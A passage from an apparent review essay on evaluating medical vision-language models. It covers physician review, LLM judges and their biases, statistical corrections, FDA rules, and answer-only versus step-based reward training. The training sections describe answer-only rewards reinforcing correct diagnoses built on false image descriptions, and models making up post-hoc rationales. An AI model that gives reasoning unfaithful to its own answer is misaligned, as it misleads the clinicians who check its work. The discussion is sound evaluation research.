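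That range is rough because the kappa comes from 34 internal medicine cases, rated with three labels, while the rate covers all nine specialties. Two physicians who have read the same official explanation may also make the same mistakes. Their agreement would then overstate their accuracy, and the true rate could lie outside the range.

To do better, researchers would need a set of descriptions already known to be flawed or sound, perhaps because a panel of specialists had discussed each one. Suppose they had 40 of each, and the reviewer showed a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 on them. Lee and colleagues' variance formula would then give the corrected rate of 24.6% a 95% interval of about 10% to 39%. The interval for the uncorrected 27.2% is narrower, about 21% to 34%, because it is calculated as if the reviewer made no errors.

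### Clinician-written references and model judges

A model judge can grade far more responses than a physician has time for. Published figures for agreement between such judges and physicians can be high, but many come from an easier task than finding hidden flaws.

The easiest task is deciding whether two short answers mean the same thing. *GRASP* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to compare answers to medical image questions with the reference answers. Two physicians, who could see the images, independently labeled 200 of these pairs and agreed on 179 of them, with a kappa of 0.79. The model gave the same label as the physicians on 168 of the 179, or 93.9%. In ten of the other eleven, the physicians considered the answers equivalent and the model did not. The 93.9% excludes the 21 pairs on which the physicians disagreed, which were presumably the hardest.

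*RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) uses a similar judge for questions about CT and MRI scans. The judge's prompt contains the question, the standard answer and the model's answer, but not the scan. Two people checked 380 of its verdicts, and they could mark a response as more precise than the standard answer, while the judge could only call it correct or incorrect. Judges of this kind automatically grade free-text answers by outcome alone, so they would pass every correct answer that rests on flawed reasoning.

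Grading a rationale is harder, and it seems to require something written by an expert. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) had a judge model score medical rationales with and without an expert's reference rationale for the same question. The judge's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87 when it had the reference, but at only 0.01 to 0.27 when it didn't.

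The scores also depended on the judge. Ten judges graded the same rationales from one model. Several large judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small ones gave averages between 0.70 and 0.89. A high score can therefore result from a lenient judge rather than good reasoning.

A clinician can also write a rubric, a list of points to check. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites evidence from general-purpose tests that rubrics written for a particular question work better than broad ones. For the sclerosis item, a rubric might require the response to mention calcium along the peritoneum and a thickened membrane. With that rubric, a judge that had never seen the scan could have caught the error in "no overt calcifications". The clinician writes the rubric only once, and it can then be used to check any number of models.

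But a rubric covers only the errors its writer anticipated. Like a lay rater, a judge without the image could not check the liver lesions in the question about skin disease and cancer.

A judge that does receive the image could in principle check everything, but only if it can interpret the image accurately, which is the ability in doubt in the model it grades. Leading models often still describe findings that researchers have erased from an image, and a judge with that tendency would approve an invented finding if it was typical of the disease. None of the validation figures given here measures how often a judge misses a false image description when the final answer is right.

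*Breaking Failure Cascades* comes closer than the others, because its judge grades the individual reasoning steps in answers to medical image questions. The paper reports 84.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.709 between two evaluators, apparently the judge and a medical student. There was only one student, who is not a specialist. Cost was again the obstacle, because the 600 responses averaged 3.9 steps each and the researchers considered it too expensive to make the roughly 2,340 judgments needed to check them all.

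Physicians' own errors also limit how closely a judge can agree with them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This could mean that the judges are as good as physicians, or that the physicians' marks are too inconsistent to reveal the difference. For example, the reviewer in the first row of the table above has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. A judge that never made a mistake would agree with that reviewer only 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68. If a judge has a kappa of 0.68 with a single physician, we can't tell from that alone which of them made the errors.

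A judge can also agree with clinicians for the wrong reasons, as the title of *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* suggests. For example, it might mark a rationale as flawed for being short, while the physician objects to a false statement about the scan. Studies that compare only the verdicts miss this, just as checking only a model's final answers misses flaws in its reasoning.

LLM judges may also favor their own writing. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that this bias can distort comparisons between models even when the judge's overall agreement with people looks high.

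### Repeating the question in different forms

Another substitute, which doesn't require reading explanations, is to check whether a model still answers correctly when the form of a question changes. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, EACL 2026) tested models on seven forms of each question. One was the original multiple-choice question and another had no options. The rest changed the labels or the position of the right answer, asked for all the wrong options, or replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options". GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the forms, but it answered only 58.0% of the questions correctly in all seven.

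Counting an item as correct only if the model answers every form of it correctly is a good way to remove lucky guesses, and it takes no physician time for each new model. When the researchers withheld the questions and showed three models only the answer options, the models still typically chose the right one 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the share of items they got right in every form fell sharply.

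But the questions in *ReMedQA* contain no images, and the researchers acknowledge that they mainly measure the accuracy of answers, not the reasoning. GPT-4V might choose sclerosis in all seven forms of an image-based question and wrongly report no calcium every time. Consistent answers are therefore evidence that a model isn't guessing, but they don't show that its description of the image is true.

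### Sending experts only the doubtful cases

*ReMedQA* also shows that judges tend to make errors more often on answers that don't clearly match an option. Its first judge matches each free-text answer to one of the original options, and people who checked 300 of these matches agreed with 95.5% of them. When the first judge found no clear match, which happened for at most 10% of the answers in each dataset, a stronger model decided whether the answer was right. A medical specialist reviewed 200 of those decisions and considered about 81% fully correct, 7% partly acceptable and the rest wrong. Expert time is probably better spent on these unclear answers than on a random sample.

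Disagreement among several judges can help identify doubtful cases. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), experts labeled 125 answers to medical image questions, made up of all 55 on which the judges had disagreed and 70 on which they had been unanimous. Checking unanimous answers is essential because judges that make the same mistake will agree with each other.

This example uses invented numbers to show how such a sample gives a flaw rate. Suppose judges grade 1,000 rationales and disagree on 200. Experts read all 200 and find 90 flawed. They also read a random 100 of the other 800 and find 10 flawed, which suggests about 80 flaws among the 800. The estimated flaw rate is (90 + 80)/1,000 = 17%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 21%. The experts read 300 rationales instead of 1,000. If they had read only the 200 disputed ones and trusted the judges on the rest, they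 would have missed nearly half of the flaws.

It would be simpler if a judge could flag uncertain cases for someone else to review. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* notes that medical language models often fail to abstain when they are uncertain, and that it is unclear whether judges can do better.

The alternative is to let a judge grade every response and use expert labels to correct its total with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Lee and colleagues calculate how many labels this takes. In one example, the judge correctly grades 90% of correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones. Even if it grades an unlimited number of responses, getting a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 expert-labeled responses, roughly as many as in the whole GPT-4V review. They reduce this number by first labeling about ten correct and ten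 incorrect responses, to see which the judge gets wrong more often, and then choosing how many more of each to label.

Calibrating the correction once and reusing it for every new model would save work, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this is risky. The correction divides by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When Mistral Large judged answers to a set of biology questions, this quantity was 0.38 for one model's responses and only 0.09 for another's. With a divisor that small, even a slight error in it can change the corrected result substantially. In the biology comparison, using one model's calibration for both could lead researchers to conclude confidently that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

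Fiedler found that a different correction worked better. It takes the flaw rate experts found in the labeled sample and adds the difference between the judge's rate on all responses and its rate on that sample. If experts find flaws in 30% of the sample, and the judge flags 20% of the sample and 24% of all responses, the estimate is up to 34%, depending on how much weight the adjustment gets. This method generally needs expert labels for responses from the model being evaluated, so labels for GPT-4V's responses would not be enough to estimate the hidden-flaw rate of a model from 2026.

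## Whether a wrong image description matters when the diagnosis is right

Measuring hidden flaws takes a lot of expert time, so it is worthwhile only if the flaws matter. GPT-4V's description wrongly stated that the sclerosis scan showed no calcium, but its diagnosis was correct. A doctor who acted on that diagnosis would have treated the right condition.

### The case for judging by results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilizes mood. They used both drugs because patients got better. But convincing explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong.

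Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that developers should carefully test a diagnostic system's accuracy on the task it will do, and that hospitals should use it only for that task. They argue that choosing a less accurate system because its reasoning is easier to follow leads to more missed diagnoses. They add that doctors also rely on associations they can't fully explain, and can make up plausible reasons for a decision afterward.

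The comparison with drugs is limited because GPT-4V gave a false description of the patient, which is different from not knowing how aspirin works.

Another argument is that explanations can make a system seem more reliable than its test results justify. This is a reason against relying on an explanation when treating a patient, but not against grading explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems and catch their flaws. The physician review of GPT-4V was an audit of this kind.

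A simple count of hidden flaws also gives a slip in a background fact the same weight as a missed tumor. Jin and colleagues did not have anyone grade explanations written by physicians, so we don't know how much better than GPT-4V a physician would have done.

### How often people are right for the wrong reasons

The closest comparable figure for humans comes from *Guessing right*, a study of how medical students reached their diagnoses in virtual cases, most of them about patients who were short of breath. The students reached 7% of their correct diagnoses through a faulty diagnostic process. The causes included gaps in knowledge of how diseases work, weak diagnostic skills and mistaken ideas about what caused what.

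Faulty reasoning lay behind 7% of the correct diagnoses. The researchers consider this a good result because it is far below 30%, which is roughly how often a student would be right by guessing among the three diagnoses that remained plausible after the medical history. But the 7% counts only correct diagnoses, so it can't be compared with the success rate of guessing. If faulty reasoning leads to the right diagnosis 30% of the time, then it also led to about 16 wrong diagnoses for every 7 right ones.

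GPT-4V's rate of 35.5% is five times the students' 7%, but much of the gap may come from the images. Its rates for flawed knowledge and flawed reasoning alone are much closer to 7%. The criteria also differed, since a false statement in GPT-4V's rationale counted as a flaw even if the diagnosis didn't depend on it.

A fair comparison would have physicians write explanations for the same image quiz, in the same three sections, and mix them with the model's. Reviewers would mark them all without knowing who wrote which. If the physicians' explanations had flaws 20% of the time, GPT-4V's 35.5% would look much less alarming.

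### What doctors do with a flawed explanation

If doctors notice that an explanation is false and reject the correct diagnosis that comes with it, the flaw harms patients directly. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the NEJM Image Challenge and asked them to type in a diagnosis instead of choosing an option. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

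The table shows how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice:

| Form of advice | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

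The second column describes hidden flaws. In the step-by-step reasoning group, radiologists agreed with a correct diagnosis about equally often whether the explanation was right or wrong. In the other two groups, agreement was 9 to 13 points lower when the explanation was wrong. However, the columns contain different cases, so the cases with wrong explanations may have been harder. Agreement also includes radiologists who would have reached the same diagnosis without help.

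Spitzer and colleagues don't say how many of GPT-4's correct diagnoses came with a wrong explanation, but we can work it out for the step-by-step group. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right in that format, and 23 radiologists saw each one. Only an eight-eight split of those 16 cases can produce both percentages, 90.8% (167 of 184) and 94.0% (173 of 184), so half of the correct diagnoses had a wrong explanation. With only 16 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 75%, which is consistent with the 35.5% that Jin and colleagues found.

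The false explanations don't seem to have led many radiologists to abandon a correct diagnosis, which supports the outcome side on that narrow point. The results don't show that the radiologists noticed the errors, because they were asked only to name a disease and not to correct the text.

The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this mainly to radiologists being able to check the reasoning and reject bad advice. I doubt this is the whole explanation. The radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with little or no explanation (25.0% to 30.6%). GPT-4 itself was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%) or a list, judged by the first item (65%). Step-by-step reasoning still showed a benefit in a regression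 that accounted for whether the advice was correct, but the researchers found no significant benefit in cases where GPT-4 did equally well in all three formats.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, including those that had its advice. The advised groups would have scored higher by always agreeing with the model than by checking its reasoning, which supports judging it by its results, at least on this quiz.

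In an earlier experiment on chest X-rays, the correctness of AI advice affected physicians' accuracy much more than the type of explanation did. In 2022, researchers gave 220 US physicians simulated AI advice, explained with either a box around the suspicious area or a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with the boxes and 85.3% with the examples. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with the boxes and 26.1% with the examples. The boxes also made physicians agree with the advice more quickly than the examples did, even when it was wrong, which is consistent with the false-comfort argument. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help overall.

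*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* found that radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were more accurate when an AI's verdicts came with explanations. Across 50 images, their balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which they correctly identified abnormal and normal images, was 83.8% in the group with explanations and 79.1% in the group without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. By my arithmetic, the share of normal images they correctly cleared rose from about 68% to 77%. This is a good reason not to compare systems only by their own accuracy, because patients receive the decision of a doctor using the system, and a slightly less accurate system could lead to better decisions.

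Most studies measure trust, which is less informative because more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found that explanations raised trust in four of the seven medical imaging studies it reviewed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who agreed with the AI's diagnosis trusted it only slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own (a correlation of 0.087). A doctor who agrees with a diagnosis may not look closely at the reasons, and a competent doctor will tend to agree with the correct diagnoses where hidden flaws occur.

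The kind of explanation affects which errors a doctor can catch. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions but was less useful for finding errors in how the software used them to assign a stage. A written image description likewise helps a doctor only with the claims the doctor checks against the image.

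### Why a quiz score is not a patient outcome

Doctors accepted lithium because it helped patients, but a score on the Image Challenge doesn't show that a model helps patients. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that benchmarks are useful for finding promising models but cannot justify deploying them. It points out that many health AI systems with strong accuracy on past data failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores helped patients. This should trouble people who think only outcomes matter at least as much as people who care about reasoning.

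In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation, says that multiple-choice questions don't indicate real performance even for doctors. The article also cites a review of language-model studies in health care, only 5% of which used real patient data.

Unlike test questions, real cases don't come with five answer options. In the earlier illustrative calculation, GPT-5 read 46% of the images, and lucky guesses raised its score to 66%. If guessing never worked without the options, its accuracy would fall to 46%.

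We can't tell from published scores how much accuracy drops when the answer options are removed. GPT-4V scored 61% on 934 Image Challenge items with options. GPT-4 scored 65% to 80% without options in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, although removing the options should have made the task harder. The choice of cases probably explains the higher scores, since those researchers used only 20 radiology cases and left out the ones they considered too easy or too difficult. Measuring the drop would require testing one model on the same images with and without the options.

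Quizzes also feature rare diseases far more often than clinics do. Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024) suggest in *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input* that doctors adjust for this when they know a case comes from a quiz, but that researchers had not been giving language models this information. They tested whether telling GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the cases came from a quiz would improve the models' diagnoses on 150 neuroradiology cases, and they present doing so as a key to higher accuracy.

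Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters:

odds after a finding = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a finding is 20 times as common in a rare disease as in a common one, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 20. In a quiz that uses both diseases equally often, the odds after the finding are 20 to 1, so the rare disease is about 95% likely. In a clinic that sees 200 patients with the common disease for every patient with the rare one, the odds are 20 to 200, so the rare disease is about 9% likely. A model that reads the finding correctly can adapt if it learns how common the diseases are in that clinic. A model that picks the rare disease because quizzes overrepresent rare diseases will usually be wrong there, even if both models had the same quiz score.

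### Shortcuts that stop working

The same problem can arise when a system moves between hospitals. If a model has learned that images from a particular scanner tend to come from very sick patients, it may be accurate at the hospital where it learned this and much less accurate at one that uses the scanner for all its patients.

In a well-known case, software that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as safer than average. This was correct in the data because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care could have sent home the patients who needed it most. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose handling of asthma they could see and correct.

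Defenders of outcome testing reply that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that using it for a different decision would have been the mistake. A trial of that decision could have revealed the problem without anyone examining the model's reasoning, but it would have exposed patients to the error first. The researchers found the error by examining the model.

The pneumonia researchers could inspect how their model weighed asthma. A vision-language model's written rationale doesn't show how the model weighed its inputs, so removing or editing the image is a better way to look for shortcuts. Hospitals can also keep checking results after the scanner or patients change, but they need confirmed diagnoses, which may take months to collect.

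### When the description is what the doctor uses

Some new products make the image description their main output. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two that received a Breakthrough Device designation in 2026 from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Cognita Chest X-Ray is a vision-language model that drafts preliminary findings, and Aidoc's First Read drafts text for radiology reports. A physician reviews both products' drafts. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but doesn't mean the FDA has cleared either product for sale.

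In a product like this, "no overt calcifications" would be an error in the output even if the diagnosis were right. If the reviewing physician missed the error, it would enter the patient's record. A radiologist who compared the next scan with that report might mistake old calcium deposits for new ones and think the disease was getting worse.

A wrong description can also leave out a second problem. When GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 diagnosed the pregnant woman's ovarian cyst, they left out a harmless nodule. A similar nodule in another patient with the same kind of cyst might not be harmless, and a doctor who relied on the description wouldn't know there was something to rule out. Hidden-flaw rates don't measure how often such an omission would change a patient's care, which is probably the most useful number for settling this dispute.

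US rules treat reading an image separately from explaining a recommendation. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria, according to FDA officials Faruq and Deoras in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. For this, the FDA recommends providing relevant patient information and a plain-language description of how the software works, the data behind it and its validation results. Another criterion is that the software must not analyze medical images, so a model that reads scans is a medical device however well its recommendations are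 explained. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, but it does intend to regulate the same software if it produces the findings from the image.

### Where results are enough

When the diagnosis is right, the harm from a flawed image description depends on how people use the description. Suppose system A correctly diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients but gives flawed descriptions for 270 of those 900. System B correctly diagnoses 850 and gives flawed descriptions for 70 of those 850. Choosing B means 50 more wrong diagnoses but 200 fewer flawed descriptions alongside correct ones. If we ignore the descriptions that accompany wrong diagnoses, B is better only if a flawed description does, on average, more than a quarter as much harm as a wrong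 diagnosis (50/200).

A narrow classifier that gives no description can't do harm through a wrong one. Scientific American's *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer* mentions the first FDA-approved AI-aided diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, which uses only photographs of the eye. The article argues that doctors need to know why an AI reached its decision. But if a trial in ordinary clinics shows that such a system finds the disease reliably, and the clinics keep checking its accuracy as their cameras and patients change, I don't see what a written explanation would add to an individual patient's care. Developers might still want one to help find out why the system fails.

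When a system drafts reports, a wrong description could in some cases easily do more than a quarter of the harm of a wrong diagnosis, since other doctors may act on the description. Developers of these systems need to test the findings as well as the main diagnosis. Many products will fall in between, such as one that gives a doctor a diagnosis with its reasons. The developer could either leave out the reasons and test only the diagnosis, or show them and test how accurate they are and how they affect doctors' decisions.

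The FDA is considering an approach that would allow for these differences. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The discussion paper suggests benchmarking a device first, then confirming in clinical conditions that it performs as intended. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the proposed risk categories would depend on how much the device does by itself and how serious the consequences of relying on an error would be. The discussion paper is not yet guidance, and the evidence could range from tests on past patient data to randomized trials. A useful test of a model that drafts reports would count the false and missing findings in the draft and again in the report the radiologist signs.

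## Training on correct answers or on checked steps

Developers use grades to train models as well as to test them. If the grade covers only the final answer, training rewards a correct diagnosis even when the image description is false, and the model becomes more likely to write similar responses.

### How a grade changes the model

Many medical vision-language models since 2025 have learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several responses to the same question. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ChestX-Reasoner*, describe how it works:

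1. The model writes a group of responses to one question.
2. A scoring rule gives each response a reward, *r*ᵢ.
3. The training software converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the response is above or below the group's average: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation).
4. The software adjusts the model's weights to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Two limits keep each adjustment small and stop the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

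Suppose a model writes four responses to the sclerosis question, one of each possible kind. The table compares a reward for the answer alone with a reward that adds 0.5 for a sound image description.

| Response | Answer-only reward | Advantage | Reward with 0.5 for description | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound description | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.34 |
| Right answer, false description | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.45 |
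| Wrong answer, sound description | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Wrong answer, false description | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.34 |

Training that rewards only the final answer reinforces the correct response that reports no calcium as strongly as the one that describes the calcium. Jin and colleagues' physicians found flaws in the rationales behind 60 of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers. Training it this way on the same questions would have rewarded those 60 rationales as much as the 109 sound ones.

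The bonus reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the correct response with the false description still has a positive advantage. With a bonus of *b*, its reward is (1 − *b*)/2 above the average, so training stops reinforcing it only when the description counts for as much as the answer. If the description counts for more, training starts to reinforce wrong diagnoses that come with good descriptions. A developer could instead give a reward of 1 only when both parts are right. The advantages would then be +1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for the other three. This discourages correct answers with false descriptions, but it also gives no credit for an accurate description followed by a wrong choice.

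The effect on descriptions depends on the whole group, though. In the answer-only column, sound and false descriptions each appear once with +1 and once with −1, so the effects roughly cancel. Answer-only training therefore neither pushes this model toward false descriptions nor corrects them. With the bonus, the advantages of the two sound descriptions add up to about +0.9 and those of the two false ones to about −0.9.

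The difference is larger on questions the model always gets right, where correct answers can hide false descriptions. If all four answers are correct, the answer-only rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, however many of its descriptions are false. If only one of the four descriptions is false, the description bonus gives that response an advantage of −1.73.

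### What the experiments in mathematics found

The comparison between the two kinds of training began with grade-school word problems, where Uesato and colleagues used a simpler method than GRPO. For answer-based training, they had a model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those with the right final answer. For process-based training, they used human-written solutions or human labels for individual steps.

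The best-known result is a fall in trace error, the share of correct answers with a wrong step, from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from earlier work on a larger model that was given only a few worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% comes from a model that learned from human-written solutions and then trained against a reward model, a second model that scores solutions, which had learned only from whether final answers were right. The fall therefore doesn't measure the difference between answer-based and process-based training.

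These results, all from the same base model, make a fairer comparison:

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

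The two approaches produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on answers left far more wrong steps. The exact rates are uncertain because raters often disagreed. For example, the 19.8% is an average, and it would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error or 31.7% if one was enough.

In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses in two days. The answer-trained model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. It got the right answer, 12, so the answer-based method would have kept the solution as a good example.

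Answer-based training needs much less labeling, with one to four tokens of human-written text per problem compared with hundreds for the written solutions. Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human judgments of individual steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the answer labels it learned from. The model apparently learned to check steps because that was easier than working out the answer.

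If this worked for medical images, an answer key would be enough to train a reward model that checks descriptions. But the researchers warn that the method may depend on wrong steps seldom leading to the right answer, as in mathematics, so it will probably work less well on medical quizzes.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* made the comparison on harder, competition-style problems, with 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. Its researchers trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The reward model trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on answers.

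The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data. The large step-trained model supplied the labels in place of people. Training on steps still worked better. However, these scores measure only final answers. They show that checking steps helped to find right answers, but not how many of the chosen solutions had sound steps.

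### Why a description is harder to check than algebra

One solution in *Let's Verify Step by Step* goes from 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7) to 5*x* = 6*x* − 14. A reader or a simple program can check the second line against the first. But a finding such as "no overt calcifications" doesn't follow from an earlier line, so a reviewer has to compare it with the scan. A program could do that only if it could already read scans well.

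The final answer is also a weaker check on an image description than on algebra. An algebra mistake usually leads to a wrong result, but GPT-4V's mistake about calcium did not change its diagnosis. A description can also be entirely true but omit the finding that matters, as GPT-5.1's description of the ovarian cyst omitted the nodule.

For these reasons, developers often check descriptions against something other than the image, such as a radiologist's report, an expert's annotations, laboratory measurements or another model's judgment.

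### Rewarding the answer alone

In *MedVLM-R1*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with GRPO on 600 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans. A response earned one point for putting some reasoning and an answer in the required format and another for choosing the right letter, so the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

The reward method raised average accuracy on MRI, CT and X-ray questions from 55% to 78%. On X-rays, which were not in the training questions, accuracy rose from 53% to 69%. Training the same base model to reproduce the correct answers directly lowered its X-ray accuracy to 34%, so the reward method generalized much better.

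Pan and colleagues did not measure grounding, but their examples suggest that the reasoning was often weak. Asked about a spine MRI, the model ruled out stomach ulcers and liver cirrhosis because the scan showed a spine. It then chose a spinal cord problem over nerve compression without saying why. In another response, the model's only reasoning was a statement that it would analyze the image, followed by the correct letter. That response would have earned full marks in training. The researchers acknowledge that the model may sometimes have made up an explanation after settling on an answer.

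*Med-R1* (2025), which used similar rule-based rewards across eight types of medical image, concluded that having a model reason is not enough, because what matters is how good the reasoning is and how well it fits the field.

*Beyond Accuracy* did measure dependence on the image, in the version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had extra training with rewards for correct answers to image questions. That training raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which Zafar and colleagues, who tested the same model, found could be chance. The share of answers that changed when a different image replaced the original fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. This fall is harder to explain as chance, since it is about 2.4 standard errors even if we treat the two rates as independent. (The two papers give matching figures but describe the replacement differently. *Beyond Accuracy* calls it a random image from the same question set,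 and Zafar and colleagues call it the original image cut up and scrambled.)

The clearest example is PMC-VQA, the question set that supplied the training data. After training, accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the right image and from 25% to 44% with the replacement image. Most of what the model learned about these questions therefore seems to help even without the right image. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, but a 19-point rise is unlikely to be chance.

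Such gains may not require training images. A version trained on text-only medical questions improved from 54% to 63% on VQA-RAD, the radiology set, the same gain as the version trained with images.

### Rewarding agreement with a radiologist's report

Radiologists' reports give developers a large supply of image descriptions with little extra work. Fan and colleagues used chest X-ray reports to train their model, ChestX-Reasoner. GPT-4o turned the reports into questions with step-by-step reasoning, and ChestX-Reasoner first learned to imitate 59,000 of these examples, along with 1.2 million questions with answers but no reasoning. GRPO then rewarded the format, the answer and the share of findings in the model's reasoning that agreed with the report.

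The researchers scored reasoning from 0 to 1 by averaging three measures: whether the stated findings were correct, whether they covered the reference reasoning, and whether they were relevant. The finished model scored 0.525, compared with 0.512 for a version trained without the reward for findings, and its answers were also more accurate. The gain is small, and the reward may not explain all of it, because the finished model was also trained on extra examples in the second stage.

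Answer-only rewards had a larger effect in the same experiments, but only after the first stage. Once the model had learned from both kinds of example, the rewards raised its reasoning score from about 0.44 (calculated from the percentage gains Fan and colleagues report) to 0.512. The score barely changed when the rewards were applied directly to the base model, going from 0.349 to 0.343. The model may have needed to learn how to describe an X-ray before a reward for right answers could improve its descriptions.

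These scores compare the model's text with a report, not with the X-ray. Reports leave out many normal findings, so if the model's text describes something as normal and the report doesn't mention it, the scoring rule counts the description as correct. A model that wrote "no calcifications" would get credit even if the radiologist had overlooked calcifications or considered them too minor to report.

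### Learning from regions that experts marked

In *S-Chain*, three doctors annotated about 12,000 brain MRI slices from 64 people, some of whom had dementia. They drew boxes around the relevant regions, described what was there and graded it on standard scales. Models then learned to reproduce the boxes, description, grade and diagnosis in that order. This was supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, so it involved no reward.

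All five models tested were more accurate when trained with the doctors' steps than when trained on the diagnosis alone. The gains ranged from 2.9 percentage points for InternVL2.5 to 13.5 for MedGemma. ExGra-Med, a medical model, went from 49.4% to 60.4%. Steps that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing the correct diagnosis also helped, but the doctors' steps raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points more.

The difference in grounding was much larger. The researchers measured the overlap between ExGra-Med's boxes and the doctors' as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The average was 25.3% after training on the doctors' steps and 4.3% after training on GPT-4.1's. A model that learns from generated steps can become more accurate while pointing to the wrong part of the brain. But 25.3% is still poor, and the test images came from only nine people.

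The researchers also gave ExGra-Med some of the correct steps at test time. Correct boxes raised its accuracy by about 2 points, and adding correct descriptions raised it to 99%. They conclude that an accurate description makes the diagnosis almost trivial. That may be true, but the test's only choices are no dementia, mild dementia and moderate dementia, so a description such as "no atrophy" also comes close to stating the answer.

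### The closest test with equal training

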